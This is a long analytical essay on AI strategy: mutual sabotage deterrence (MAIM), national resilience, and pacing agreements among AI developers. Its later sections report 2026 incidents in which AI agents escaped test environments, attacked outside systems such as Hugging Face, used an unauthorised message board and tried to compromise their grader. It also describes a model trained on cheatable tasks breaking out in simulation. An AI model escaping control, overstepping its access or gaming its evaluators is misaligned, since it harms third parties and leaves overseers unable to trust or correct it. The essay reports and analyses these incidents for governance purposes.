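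Deterrence is one of three aims in *Superintelligence Strategy*, along with competitiveness and nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. MAIM deters states that have large AI projects to lose, but it can't deter a terrorist group. For such groups, Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced chips much as governments track nuclear material, guarding models against theft, and building in safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness includes making chips at home in case a crisis cuts off supplies from Taiwan, adopting AI-enabled weapons, and writing laws for AI agents.

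Deterrence and competitiveness can conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja list the fragile chip supply chain as one of the weaknesses that make sabotage possible, and a country that produces its own chips becomes harder to disrupt. They also think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. If so, a country may frighten its rivals more as it pulls further ahead.

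MAIM conflicts with the proposal for an American Manhattan Project to build AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to find the project's data centres easily and sabotage them. Many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, and many others would be denied a security clearance. Securing the project against a superpower would take so much time and money that the United States might fall behind.

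MAIM is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off a dangerous project for some years, until states can move to a regime whose stability they can verify. If people ever attempt a recursion, Hendrycks and colleagues want it to happen under careful oversight, without the pressure of a race. In practice, neither superpower could build superintelligence unless the other at least tolerated it.

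### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* forecasts that states will threaten or carry out sabotage, and that this will stop any of them from building superintelligence alone. It also recommends that states accept this situation and make it more stable. A person could believe the forecast and be horrified by it, or doubt it and still wish that states would behave that way, but readers have often treated the two claims as one.

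Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps, using China and the United States as the example, and gives his own probability for each:

| Step in the forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

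Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. They are one analyst's judgements, but the calculation shows how much each objection matters. If China were only half as likely to act, at 30 percent, the whole forecast would fall to about 13 percent. The forecast could also be wrong for a harmless reason, which is that China might always stay close behind and so have little to fear and no reason to sabotage anything.

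In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, disputes the first step of this argument. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, at different times in different fields. If so, no single moment would offer a chance of total victory, and a rival would have nothing to prevent. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat.

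Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that no state can rely on them failing for its security. This is a good argument for watching closely, but it doesn't show that governments already believe in the danger. Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that a single clear threshold could change everything.

### How does MAIM differ from nuclear deterrence?

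Cold War stability depended on each side being able to retaliate after a nuclear first strike, so McNamara was glad when Soviet forces became harder to destroy. MAIM instead requires each side's AI projects to remain easy to disable. Mazarr says MAIM inverts the true logic of the nuclear balance, because both sides must be permanently ready to attack first.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and check whether MAIM has each one.

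| Nuclear deterrence | The corresponding problem for AI |
|---|---|
| Everyone recognises a missile launch as the line | No step in AI development is equally unmistakable |
| The target can see missiles coming | A project may be hidden, or visible but hard to assess |
| The target knows who fired | An AI-run attack could imitate another country's methods |
| Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows whether the means of response would survive |
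| Retaliation will almost certainly succeed | Sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild or move |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | An AI system might escape its operators' control |
| Both sides understand all of this | Few governments yet think in these terms |

Some of these comparisons don't apply to MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state acts because it sees a threatening project, so it need not survive an attack or discover who launched one. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM adds that wrecking a rival's AI project would not usually prevent the rival from wrecking yours. Destroying a rival's bombers on open airfields, by contrast, could prevent it from bombing you.

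The danger that a state will strike first returns as a project nears completion. According to Mazarr, a side that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could block all later attacks. Unlike two states with hidden submarine fleets, a state relying on MAIM therefore cannot wait indefinitely. It has to sabotage a rival's project after recognising the threat and before the project succeeds. If that interval is long, the state can give warnings and negotiate. If it is short, or nobody can tell when it ends, the state has a reason to strike early.

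Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The example shows that states will use force to prevent a rival from acquiring a dangerous technology. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them.

The nuclear analogy can still be useful despite such differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that the comparison often helps researchers describe strategic problems precisely and notice which nuclear solutions would fail. The review also covers a suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rivals could coexist by threatening retaliation for any attack on essential AI infrastructure. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, yet both ideas borrow from nuclear deterrence, so deterrence theory alone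 can't settle whether governments should deter an AI project or attacks on it.

### Could a rival see what is happening?

A government can't stop a project it doesn't know about. Wildeford and Delaney warn that developers could hide data centres underground or spread the work over many sites, and that even an openly run project may be hard for outsiders to assess. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than the proposal admits. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats the difficulty of seeing a critical threshold as one of the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

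Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to bury. They describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, and intelligence agencies exist to spy on rivals. Delaney also thinks that a recursion lasting months or years would give China time to notice.

The reply is more convincing about finding data centres than about learning what they are used for. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing a new AI, though spies might find out. Even so, Delaney notes that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than following its development, and that influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. The objection mainly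 weakens the forecast, since a state that misses or misjudges the danger won't act. Supporters of the recommendation can treat the objection as a reason for inspections.

### Where is the line?

No stage of AI research resembles a missile launch. A country could use salami tactics, enlarging its training runs a little at a time so that no single increase seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the line for disruption. They say that disruption would be clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were engineering its own successors without human help. But research could become automated gradually, and governments might disagree about whether a laboratory has crossed the line if AI does nine-tenths of the work and people approve the results. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would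 leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja, who summarise his objection, answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, and that governments could agree on an earlier line if necessary.

They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of NATO's airspace. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still makes it more careful.

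These examples show that a vague threat can work, but they concern acts that everyone already recognises as hostile. AI research is ordinary business, and a company could cross a vague line without meaning to challenge anyone. A government can also comply with the threat about power grids by doing nothing, whereas complying with MAIM could mean halting work that companies are already doing. The lack of a threshold therefore weakens both the forecast, because sabotage is less likely to happen when predicted, and the recommendation, because the policy is easier to misunderstand.

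### Could sabotage stop a dispersed project?

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that owners can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere, and that future methods may rely less on large sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that AI development is currently vulnerable to sabotage, and that powerful states could block supplies of the best hardware for months or years. Protecting both development and hardware supplies would divert a country's effort from the race itself. Delaney adds that a saboteur could make a government doubt its own models by tampering with them, or just by claiming to have done so. The government might then hesitate to use them for military planning.

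Part of this disagreement is about how much sabotage has to achieve. Mazarr is considering an attack on a whole national industry, which would be enormous. Delaney's six-month delay could come from disrupting one leading project. But a delay helps only if the attacker can use it to catch up or negotiate, and six months wouldn't be enough for a country that was years behind.

The objection applies directly to the forecast. It also shows a drawback of the recommendation. States that wanted MAIM to last would have to keep their AI industries easy to cripple even after learning how to protect them, which would leave those industries exposed to anyone else capable of attacking them.

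### Would anyone believe the threat?

China might consider an attack and decide against it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Most people also regard training an AI as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous, so Washington could easily dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff.

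Defenders of MAIM say the threat can begin small. Cyber operations are already common, and each further step would show the attacker was serious. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. This is plausible for the smaller steps. But a rival that ignores those will stop only if it expects the attacker to take the larger ones, which are also the most dangerous for the attacker.

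Even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a country. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a country loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or a rival wrecks it. If those outcomes are equally bad, the country may as well continue and hope to finish first.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would still be useful against such a determined country. The country would have to spend resources protecting its project, and it might choose less risky research methods to avoid attack. If it rejected every demand for talks and fortified its data centres, the others would have ample proof of its hostile intentions.

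That last inference is doubtful, because a country might fortify its data centres only because it feared theft or sabotage. Its rivals would then mistake ordinary protection for preparation for conquest, which would be a new form of the security dilemma. A better answer to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr is to make halting less damaging to a country than being sabotaged. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably also limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown. A country that halted under such a deal would at least know that its rival had halted too. The threat of sabotage would then serve mainly to get both sides to negotiate.

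### Would constant watching cause false alarms?

Chinese intelligence could mistake an unusually large commercial training run for the start of a recursion. If China then sabotaged the run, the Americans might conclude that it wanted to cripple them before a war. Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr quotes this passage in his later essay and calls this danger the worst of MAIM's faults.

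Hendrycks and Khoja think the complaint applies to races to superintelligence in general, because rivals with poor information would be tempted to attack early even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They argue that agreed steps, regular talks and inspections would make mistakes less likely than in an unstructured race. A mistaken cyberattack on a training run would also do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, provided both governments recognised it as limited.

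Abandoning MAIM wouldn't remove the fear, but a declared policy of pre-emption could add to it, because officials would prepare attack plans and expect the other side to have them too. AI data centres also serve banks, businesses and armed forces, so an attack on one might look like part of a larger attack. The risk of false alarms is a reason not to adopt MAIM as a policy, especially if governments have a less dangerous alternative, though frightened states might still behave exactly as forecast.

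### Should states adopt it?

Even with a correct forecast, governments would still have to decide whether to support MAIM or work against it. Delaney compares a nuclear war caused by sabotage, a long slowdown that the United States and China negotiate under threat of sabotage, and an American race to superintelligence that China doesn't stop. People's choice of policy will depend on how likely they consider each outcome, how hard they think it is to make AI safe, and how they feel about sharing the future with China. For example, someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who fears nuclear winter above all may refuse that risk.

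People also disagree about whether the threat is moral. RAND's critics called it "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence against a rival seeking total power. Wildeford and Delaney add that an American government might object to preserving the present balance of power, because doing so would mean giving up the chance to use AI to make the world more democratic.

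MAIM would do little for governability. It would give a foreign intelligence service some power to halt a dangerous project, but no new power to the legislature or courts of the country where the project is based. Sabotage also can't correct a faulty system or steer its development. Inspections could do more, if governments used the threat of sabotage to obtain them.

The two sides would also prepare in opposite ways. Delaney lists remote, deliberately penetrable data centres among the policies for supporters of MAIM, and hardened, dispersed ones for those who would rather see the United States race. Mazarr also wants to protect AI infrastructure, but would combine this with formal promises not to attack a rival's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly seek stability by making the AI industry more resilient.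 A government can't fully follow both approaches, because every improvement in its defences makes a rival's threat of sabotage less effective.

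## Can resilience make it safe to come second?

A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to rush towards its own or to attack the rival's laboratories. It would still lose money and influence by coming second, but it would keep its independence and could go on trying to catch up. People who favour this approach want governments to put less effort into coming first and more into limiting what they would lose by coming second.

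In RAND's model of the race, a resilient country has a higher B, the value of being second, so accelerating raises its expected prize by less. Beliefs also matter. In the exercises that Predd and colleagues ran, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive action, so an adviser who thought the country could live with second place would presumably have less reason to recommend such action.

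### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr, who considers threats of sabotage destabilising, offers an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It rests on his forecast that superhuman abilities will arrive gradually and unevenly. He argues that biology and strategic decisions involve too many interacting causes for greater intelligence to bring proportional gains. Even when AI makes a discovery, people must confirm it and factories must turn it into products, which takes years.

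If he is right, the main danger is a growing number of separate threats. Someone might use AI to design a lethal pathogen or attack a power grid, or a model might cause harm that nobody intended. Few of these threats would come from a great power, and bombing a rival's data centres would not remove them.

Mazarr's strategy has four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work.
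- **Intelligence.** American agencies would follow AI programmes in China and elsewhere, trace attacks to their source, and look for early signs of misuse or loss of control. Mazarr expects this work to become more important than reporting on foreign armies.
- **Staying close to the frontier.** The United States would keep investing in AI and its uses so that it never falls decisively behind and acts out of desperation.
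- **Societal resilience.** This is the centrepiece. The country would hide, disperse, defend and duplicate parts of its AI industry. It would also improve cybersecurity, disaster recovery and public training, and prepare essential services to run with some of their systems down.

Mazarr wants resilience to deter attacks as a secure second strike did in the Cold War. An attacker could not hope to go unpunished if its victim could still retaliate in many ways.

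Some parts of this strategy conflict. A government that hides its data centres makes it harder for a rival to confirm that it is keeping its promises, and if both governments hide theirs, both learn less from their spies. American investment to stay at the frontier may also look to Beijing much like racing. Staying close to the other country is at least an aim that both can achieve, unlike leading. Mazarr presents the strategy as a tentative idea and leaves these conflicts unresolved.

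### Riding out a breakthrough

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and then retaliating, instead of launching at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026. They think an all-out race, driven by the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, seriously endangers the United States.

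Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and would develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They want the country to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course that takes, and to leave its future leaders as many options as possible. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr puts more weight on mutual promises and on preparing society as a whole.

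According to an anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI as part of the strategy, and they call the whole strategy relatively cheap. The blogger doubts this, because duplicate sites, new agencies and diverted engineers all cost money.

An anonymous blog is weak evidence of what the strategy contains, but Mueller himself raised the problem of cost in the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues. He wrote that a country pays for most defences in advance, and that many are expensive or slow down research. The country must also protect very different things. A data centre may need shielding from missiles, software from hackers, and an engineer from assassins or bribes. Protecting most of these may achieve little, since an enemy can attack whatever remains exposed. Some attacks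 are also so cheap that an enemy might try them even with little hope of success.

The blogger also sees a contradiction in the strategy. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they would rely on a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. But an army has to build, test and practise with a new weapon, which probably gives spies more to see than a laboratory's progress on a model does.

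Mueller suggests that China might already be content to come second. It could let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and expect to make better use of the technology. Attacking American laboratories would then harm research that China hoped to exploit. A country content to come second may therefore be less dangerous to the leader, though it would still have strong reasons to spy.

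### Accidents and the value of a head start

A country might even do better by coming second. Jackson bases his argument on *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow held that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, failures combine in ways the designers didn't foresee, as when one fault starts a fire and another silences the alarm. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and have no slack, so trouble spreads before anyone understands it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it has time to spare and other ways to get things done.

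Power grids and supply chains already have both features. Jackson expects AI agents to add to the problem, because they act quickly and sometimes unpredictably. He concludes that a country should judge its success by its net benefit, meaning what it gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI earns each of two countries 100 a year before losses from accidents and misuse. Country 1 starts at once and loses 60 a year, so it nets 40. Country 2 starts three years later but is better prepared and loses only 30 a year, so it nets 70.

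| End of year | Country 1's total | Country 2's total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 0 |
| 5 | 200 | 140 |
| 7 | 280 | 280 |
| 10 | 400 | 490 |

Country 2 catches up at the end of year seven and then pulls ahead by 30 a year. But this example gives it a large advantage, since its costs are half of Country 1's. In Jackson's own illustration, the runner-up's costs are only 5 percent lower. If Country 1 still lost 60 a year, a 5 percent saving would cut Country 2's losses to 57, and it would need 43 years to catch up.

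A small reduction in losses matters much more when accidents wipe out nearly all the benefit. If Country 1 lost 95 of every 100, it would net 5. With losses 5 percent lower, Country 2 would net 9.75 and catch up in a little over six years. Resilience is worth more in the worse of the four possible futures Jackson describes, which range from occasional small "fires" that AI's benefits easily outweigh to a "firestorm" that does far more damage than AI is worth.

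The runner-up could also learn from the leader's mistakes, and a country that never tried to be first has no development debt to repay. But accidents can cross borders, so in the worse futures Country 2 would suffer from Country 1's accidents during years when Country 2 earned nothing from AI.

The example also assumes that a year's gain does not help a country earn more the next year. If each country's annual net benefit instead grew steadily by more than about 20 percent a year from the year it started, Country 1's head start would outweigh its higher costs, and Country 2 would never catch up. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) makes a similar distinction between temporary first-mover gains and leads that reinforce themselves. Jackson's argument, which uses only notional figures, is therefore strongest if accidents are costly and the leader's gains do not compound quickly.

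### What would a resilient country do?

The damage AI does depends on the society around it as well as on the system itself. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between changing the AI and adapting society to it. Developers can change what they build, who may use it and what safeguards it has. Adaptation means changing society so that the same AI, just as widespread, does less harm.

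Bernardi and colleagues want both, but they expect controls on AI itself to become less effective as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. If costs keep falling, governments would eventually have to supervise very small groups.

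They divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against those that still happen, and remedying the damage. The table gives some of their examples.

| Danger | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Criminalise interference; check that account holders are human | Run public awareness campaigns; record where pictures and videos come from | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the vote |
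| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Cooperate across borders to catch attackers | Use AI to find and repair weaknesses | Keep backup power; practise restarting the grid |
| Gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limit automation of high-stakes decisions | Require human oversight and audits; protect whistleblowers | Remove harmful systems from their positions |

Jackson adds precautions for AI agents. A firm can limit how many orders an agent places in an hour, so that a mistake produces a few unwanted deliveries instead of thousands. A household can keep some money in an account that its agent cannot reach. Operators of power and water systems can keep manual controls, even though these cost money to maintain. Local officials should find out before an emergency whether they have the legal power to disconnect a misbehaving system. Jackson also wants data centres to be able to shut down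 one customer's system without cutting off the others, which their present design makes difficult.

Firms may hesitate to pay for such measures if a careless supplier or customer could still cause them problems. Jackson notes that businesses faced the same weakest-link problem after the terrorist attacks of 2001, when collaboration between firms was suggested as the solution. He adds that governments could take the lead.

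Governments can also try to bring defensive technologies into use before attackers have the tools to overcome them. Bernardi and colleagues recommend incentives for AI companies to build and share defensive systems, citing a 2023 proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The best AI systems are usually more capable than those available to everyone, so defenders with early access could find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker systems could exploit them. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that US national defence needs entirely new elements as well as improvements to old ones.

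Some defensive technologies could make war more likely. A country with a near-perfect missile shield could attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals would have reason to act before the shield was finished. Backup power for hospitals creates no such threat. A government that wants stability should favour defences that leave its rivals able to deter an attack.

The best evidence that adaptation works comes from older technologies. Bernardi and colleagues point out that collisions with pedestrians and the number of smokers in the United Kingdom both rose and later fell, and that speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths. Some of the remedies they propose have precedents, such as rerunning elections, which Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all done.

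These cases show that deliberate measures can reduce harm, but society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI changes much faster, and its role in harm is often harder to trace. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how well their measures would work against AI.

### What if progress is sudden?

Aschenbrenner rejects Mazarr's assumption that progress will be gradual. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of his *Situational Awareness* essays, he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. New weapons and missile defences would repeatedly upset deterrence, and a country can hardly prepare for weapons that nobody has imagined.

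AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes a less exotic route to the same result. By the mid-2030s, AI might cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then afford forces large enough to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, while the rival struggled to build countermeasures in time. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, concludes that nuclear weapons only give a country without a comparable AI base more time, and that the country could not improve its defences fast enough to use it.

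Others think nuclear deterrence will hold. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, two security analysts, told Luisa Rodriguez that even a state far ahead in AI could not fully impose its will on a rival that could retaliate with a devastating nuclear strike. They accept that AI could help locate weapons, but expect physics and countermeasures to limit the gain. Fearon has similar doubts about a splendid first strike. The cheap-hardware route also requires factories and time, so the rival would probably notice the new forces being built. That warning could help it respond, but could also tempt it to strike before they were ready.

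Mazarr proposes handling a sudden advance by combining resilience with continued investment, so that neither side is ever far behind. This protects a country close behind the leader much better than one far behind. Resilience could still help a small country with no nuclear weapons and no AI industry cope with accidents and crime, but little in these strategies would stop the leader from coercing it.

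### What if attack outpaces defence?

Fearon reasons that if AI gets much better at breaking into computers, it should also get much better at finding and blocking such attacks. He considers the net effect unclear if both sides have equally good AI.

Biology looks more worrying. Fearon warns that if AGI let individuals everywhere design and release deadly pathogens, at least a few of the world's eight billion people would do so. AI might also design vaccines, but people would still have to make and distribute them. Jackson argues that a country would have to withstand the early phase of such a pandemic before other measures became available. He adds that COVID-19 showed how hard this resilience is to build, and that it may be even harder in future.

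Early access to better AI helps defenders against criminals and terrorists, who mostly have to use weaker systems. A country whose rival has the better AI lacks this advantage, because the rival could find flaws in the country's systems first. Defensive AI therefore protects the leader better than the runner-up. The runner-up has to rely more on measures that work after a successful attack, such as backups, manual controls and the ability to retaliate.

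### Could resilience encourage risk-taking?

A government that is confident it can cope with accidents may be willing to risk more of them. Jackson recommends resilience partly because it would support the race to more advanced AI by hedging against the dangers. Critics of racing could find that concerning.

In RAND's model of the race, resilience can make restraint either easier or harder to justify. In the earlier example, first place was worth 10, second place 4, and the shared cost of acceleration was 2. Holding back was the better choice for a country that thought its rival was more than 60 percent likely to do the same. Suppose resilience raises the value of second place to 6 but halves the shared cost to 1. The required probability then rises to 80 percent, so restraint requires more trust. If second place were worth 8 and the shared cost were still 1, the required probability would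 fall to 40 percent.

Resilience favours restraint when it makes losing less frightening, as a secure nuclear deterrent or guaranteed access to the winner's technology does. Resilience that only limits the damage from accidents can have the opposite effect. Governments could reduce this problem by making developers and users pay for the harm they cause. Jackson suggests clear rules on liability and insurance as incentives for firms to become more resilient, though he warns that a very large accident could overwhelm private insurers.

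Defences can also alarm a rival. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* objects that Beijing might see hardened American data centres as preparation for a technological monopoly. Mazarr's promises and public assurances are meant to prevent this, but a frightened government may give more weight to what it sees being built than to these assurances.

### What if nobody controls the leading AI?

Resilience could help against a system that has escaped control but has limited abilities. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about uncontrolled AI agents. Participants concluded that the government must prepare before such a crisis. Their priorities were rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, stronger infrastructure, and a detailed response plan.

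These preparations would offer much less protection against a superintelligence that resisted correction, because it could anticipate the response plan and attack the backups first. Bernardi and colleagues suggest removing a harmful AI from its position, but this works only while people still have the power to do it. They propose adaptation as an addition to controls on AI itself. Jackson sets aside scenarios such as human extinction and says his case for resilience is not an argument against prevention.

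In a race between states, the runner-up may survive the winner's victory. But if the winner loses control of a superintelligence, the runner-up shares the disaster, however well it has protected its own data centres and power grid. A country content to come second therefore still depends on the leader's caution, and its own resilience does nothing to make the leader more cautious.

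## Can AI developers be held to a common, safer pace?

The safety of the race also depends on how fast the leading developers choose to go. A company could slow down without stopping, for example by finishing its security work before it trains a larger model, or by studying a new model for some weeks before using it in AI research. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), by July 2026 the heads of the leading American companies were coming to agree that the industry might soon need to slow down, but that no company could risk doing so alone.

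### What a company loses by slowing alone

Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text) from November 2026 until January to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because the top American companies seldom lead one another by more than a few months, or their Chinese competitors by more than six months to a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in six weeks. It alone would bear that loss, but its competitors would also benefit from the lower risk of disaster. That benefit would be small if they kept going at full speed.

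If every company waited six weeks, none would fall behind the others. Each company could promise to wait provided that the others do, but this works only if the companies can check on each other and every serious competitor takes part. They could also adopt a common standard, such as a security test that a developer must pass before it trains a larger model. A well-prepared company would then lose little time, and outside evaluators could confirm that each company had met the standard. A law could bind companies that would not agree voluntarily.

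Amodei also hopes companies will copy good practices without any agreement. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race too. Recruits may well persuade a company to publish better safety reports, but are less likely to persuade it to give up half its lead.

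### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents escaped the closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to compromise the system grading them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its model during a structured evaluation.

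OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, as Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that those safeguards would have prevented the breach, judging by tests the company ran afterwards. If so, the incident is weak evidence about the risk from products on sale. But companies have to train and test their models before release, often without the full set of safeguards, and OpenAI lost control at this stage.

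Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after an outside tester's set-up mistake left the models connected to the internet. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked a third party's system after a testing company's error, according to a news report on Rep. Lieu's office website.

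Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest incident, which happened in April. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar points out that Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing suggests it would otherwise have found the incidents. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. A rule requiring developers to stop when they see danger would therefore have done little in April, because Anthropic had not seen the danger.

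### What the companies paused

After the July incidents, both companies paused some of their work. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The table combines information from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published a day later. Astra was OpenAI's next flagship model.

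| Company | Work it paused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some frontier training, including some for Astra | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls after two weeks |
| OpenAI | Larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | The pause lasted longer; a large run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
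| Anthropic | Tests of unreleased models' hacking ability | Internal and external tests had both resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Most training resumed after several weeks; some tasks stayed on hold |

OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold but that new safeguards made its release acceptable. In simulations based on the Hugging Face breach, an earlier model without its production safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests, and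 Astra never did. OpenAI designed these tests, set the conditions for restarting and decided that it had met them.

Anthropic's experience suggests that developers could use extra time to make models safer by checking their training tasks. By the spring of 2026, the company was creating these tasks faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to them for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10 percent, including some tasks that a model could complete by cheating. To study the effects of such flaws, its researchers later trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before that training and Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and only in simulation.

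Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety before speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs government and industry to coordinate. The July and August pauses were all of the first kind. Neither company made its pause conditional on the other's, and either could resume whenever it chose.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In its earlier safety policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in the February 2026 version. Anthropic argued that the world becomes less safe if one laboratory stops while its rivals race on, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and says that many of them need large efforts across the company.

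The argument is sound if the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that overtake it. But any developer can believe it is the careful one, and if all of them do, nobody pauses. The change also makes conditional promises harder to rely on. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know that Anthropic couldn't revise its policy again. Anthropic might answer that a pledge to stop unilaterally was never credible, and that it still favours a mechanism that binds everyone.

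### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

In late July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development. The signatories want the ability to slow down if that becomes necessary, but they do not call for an immediate pause (Fortune, 2026).

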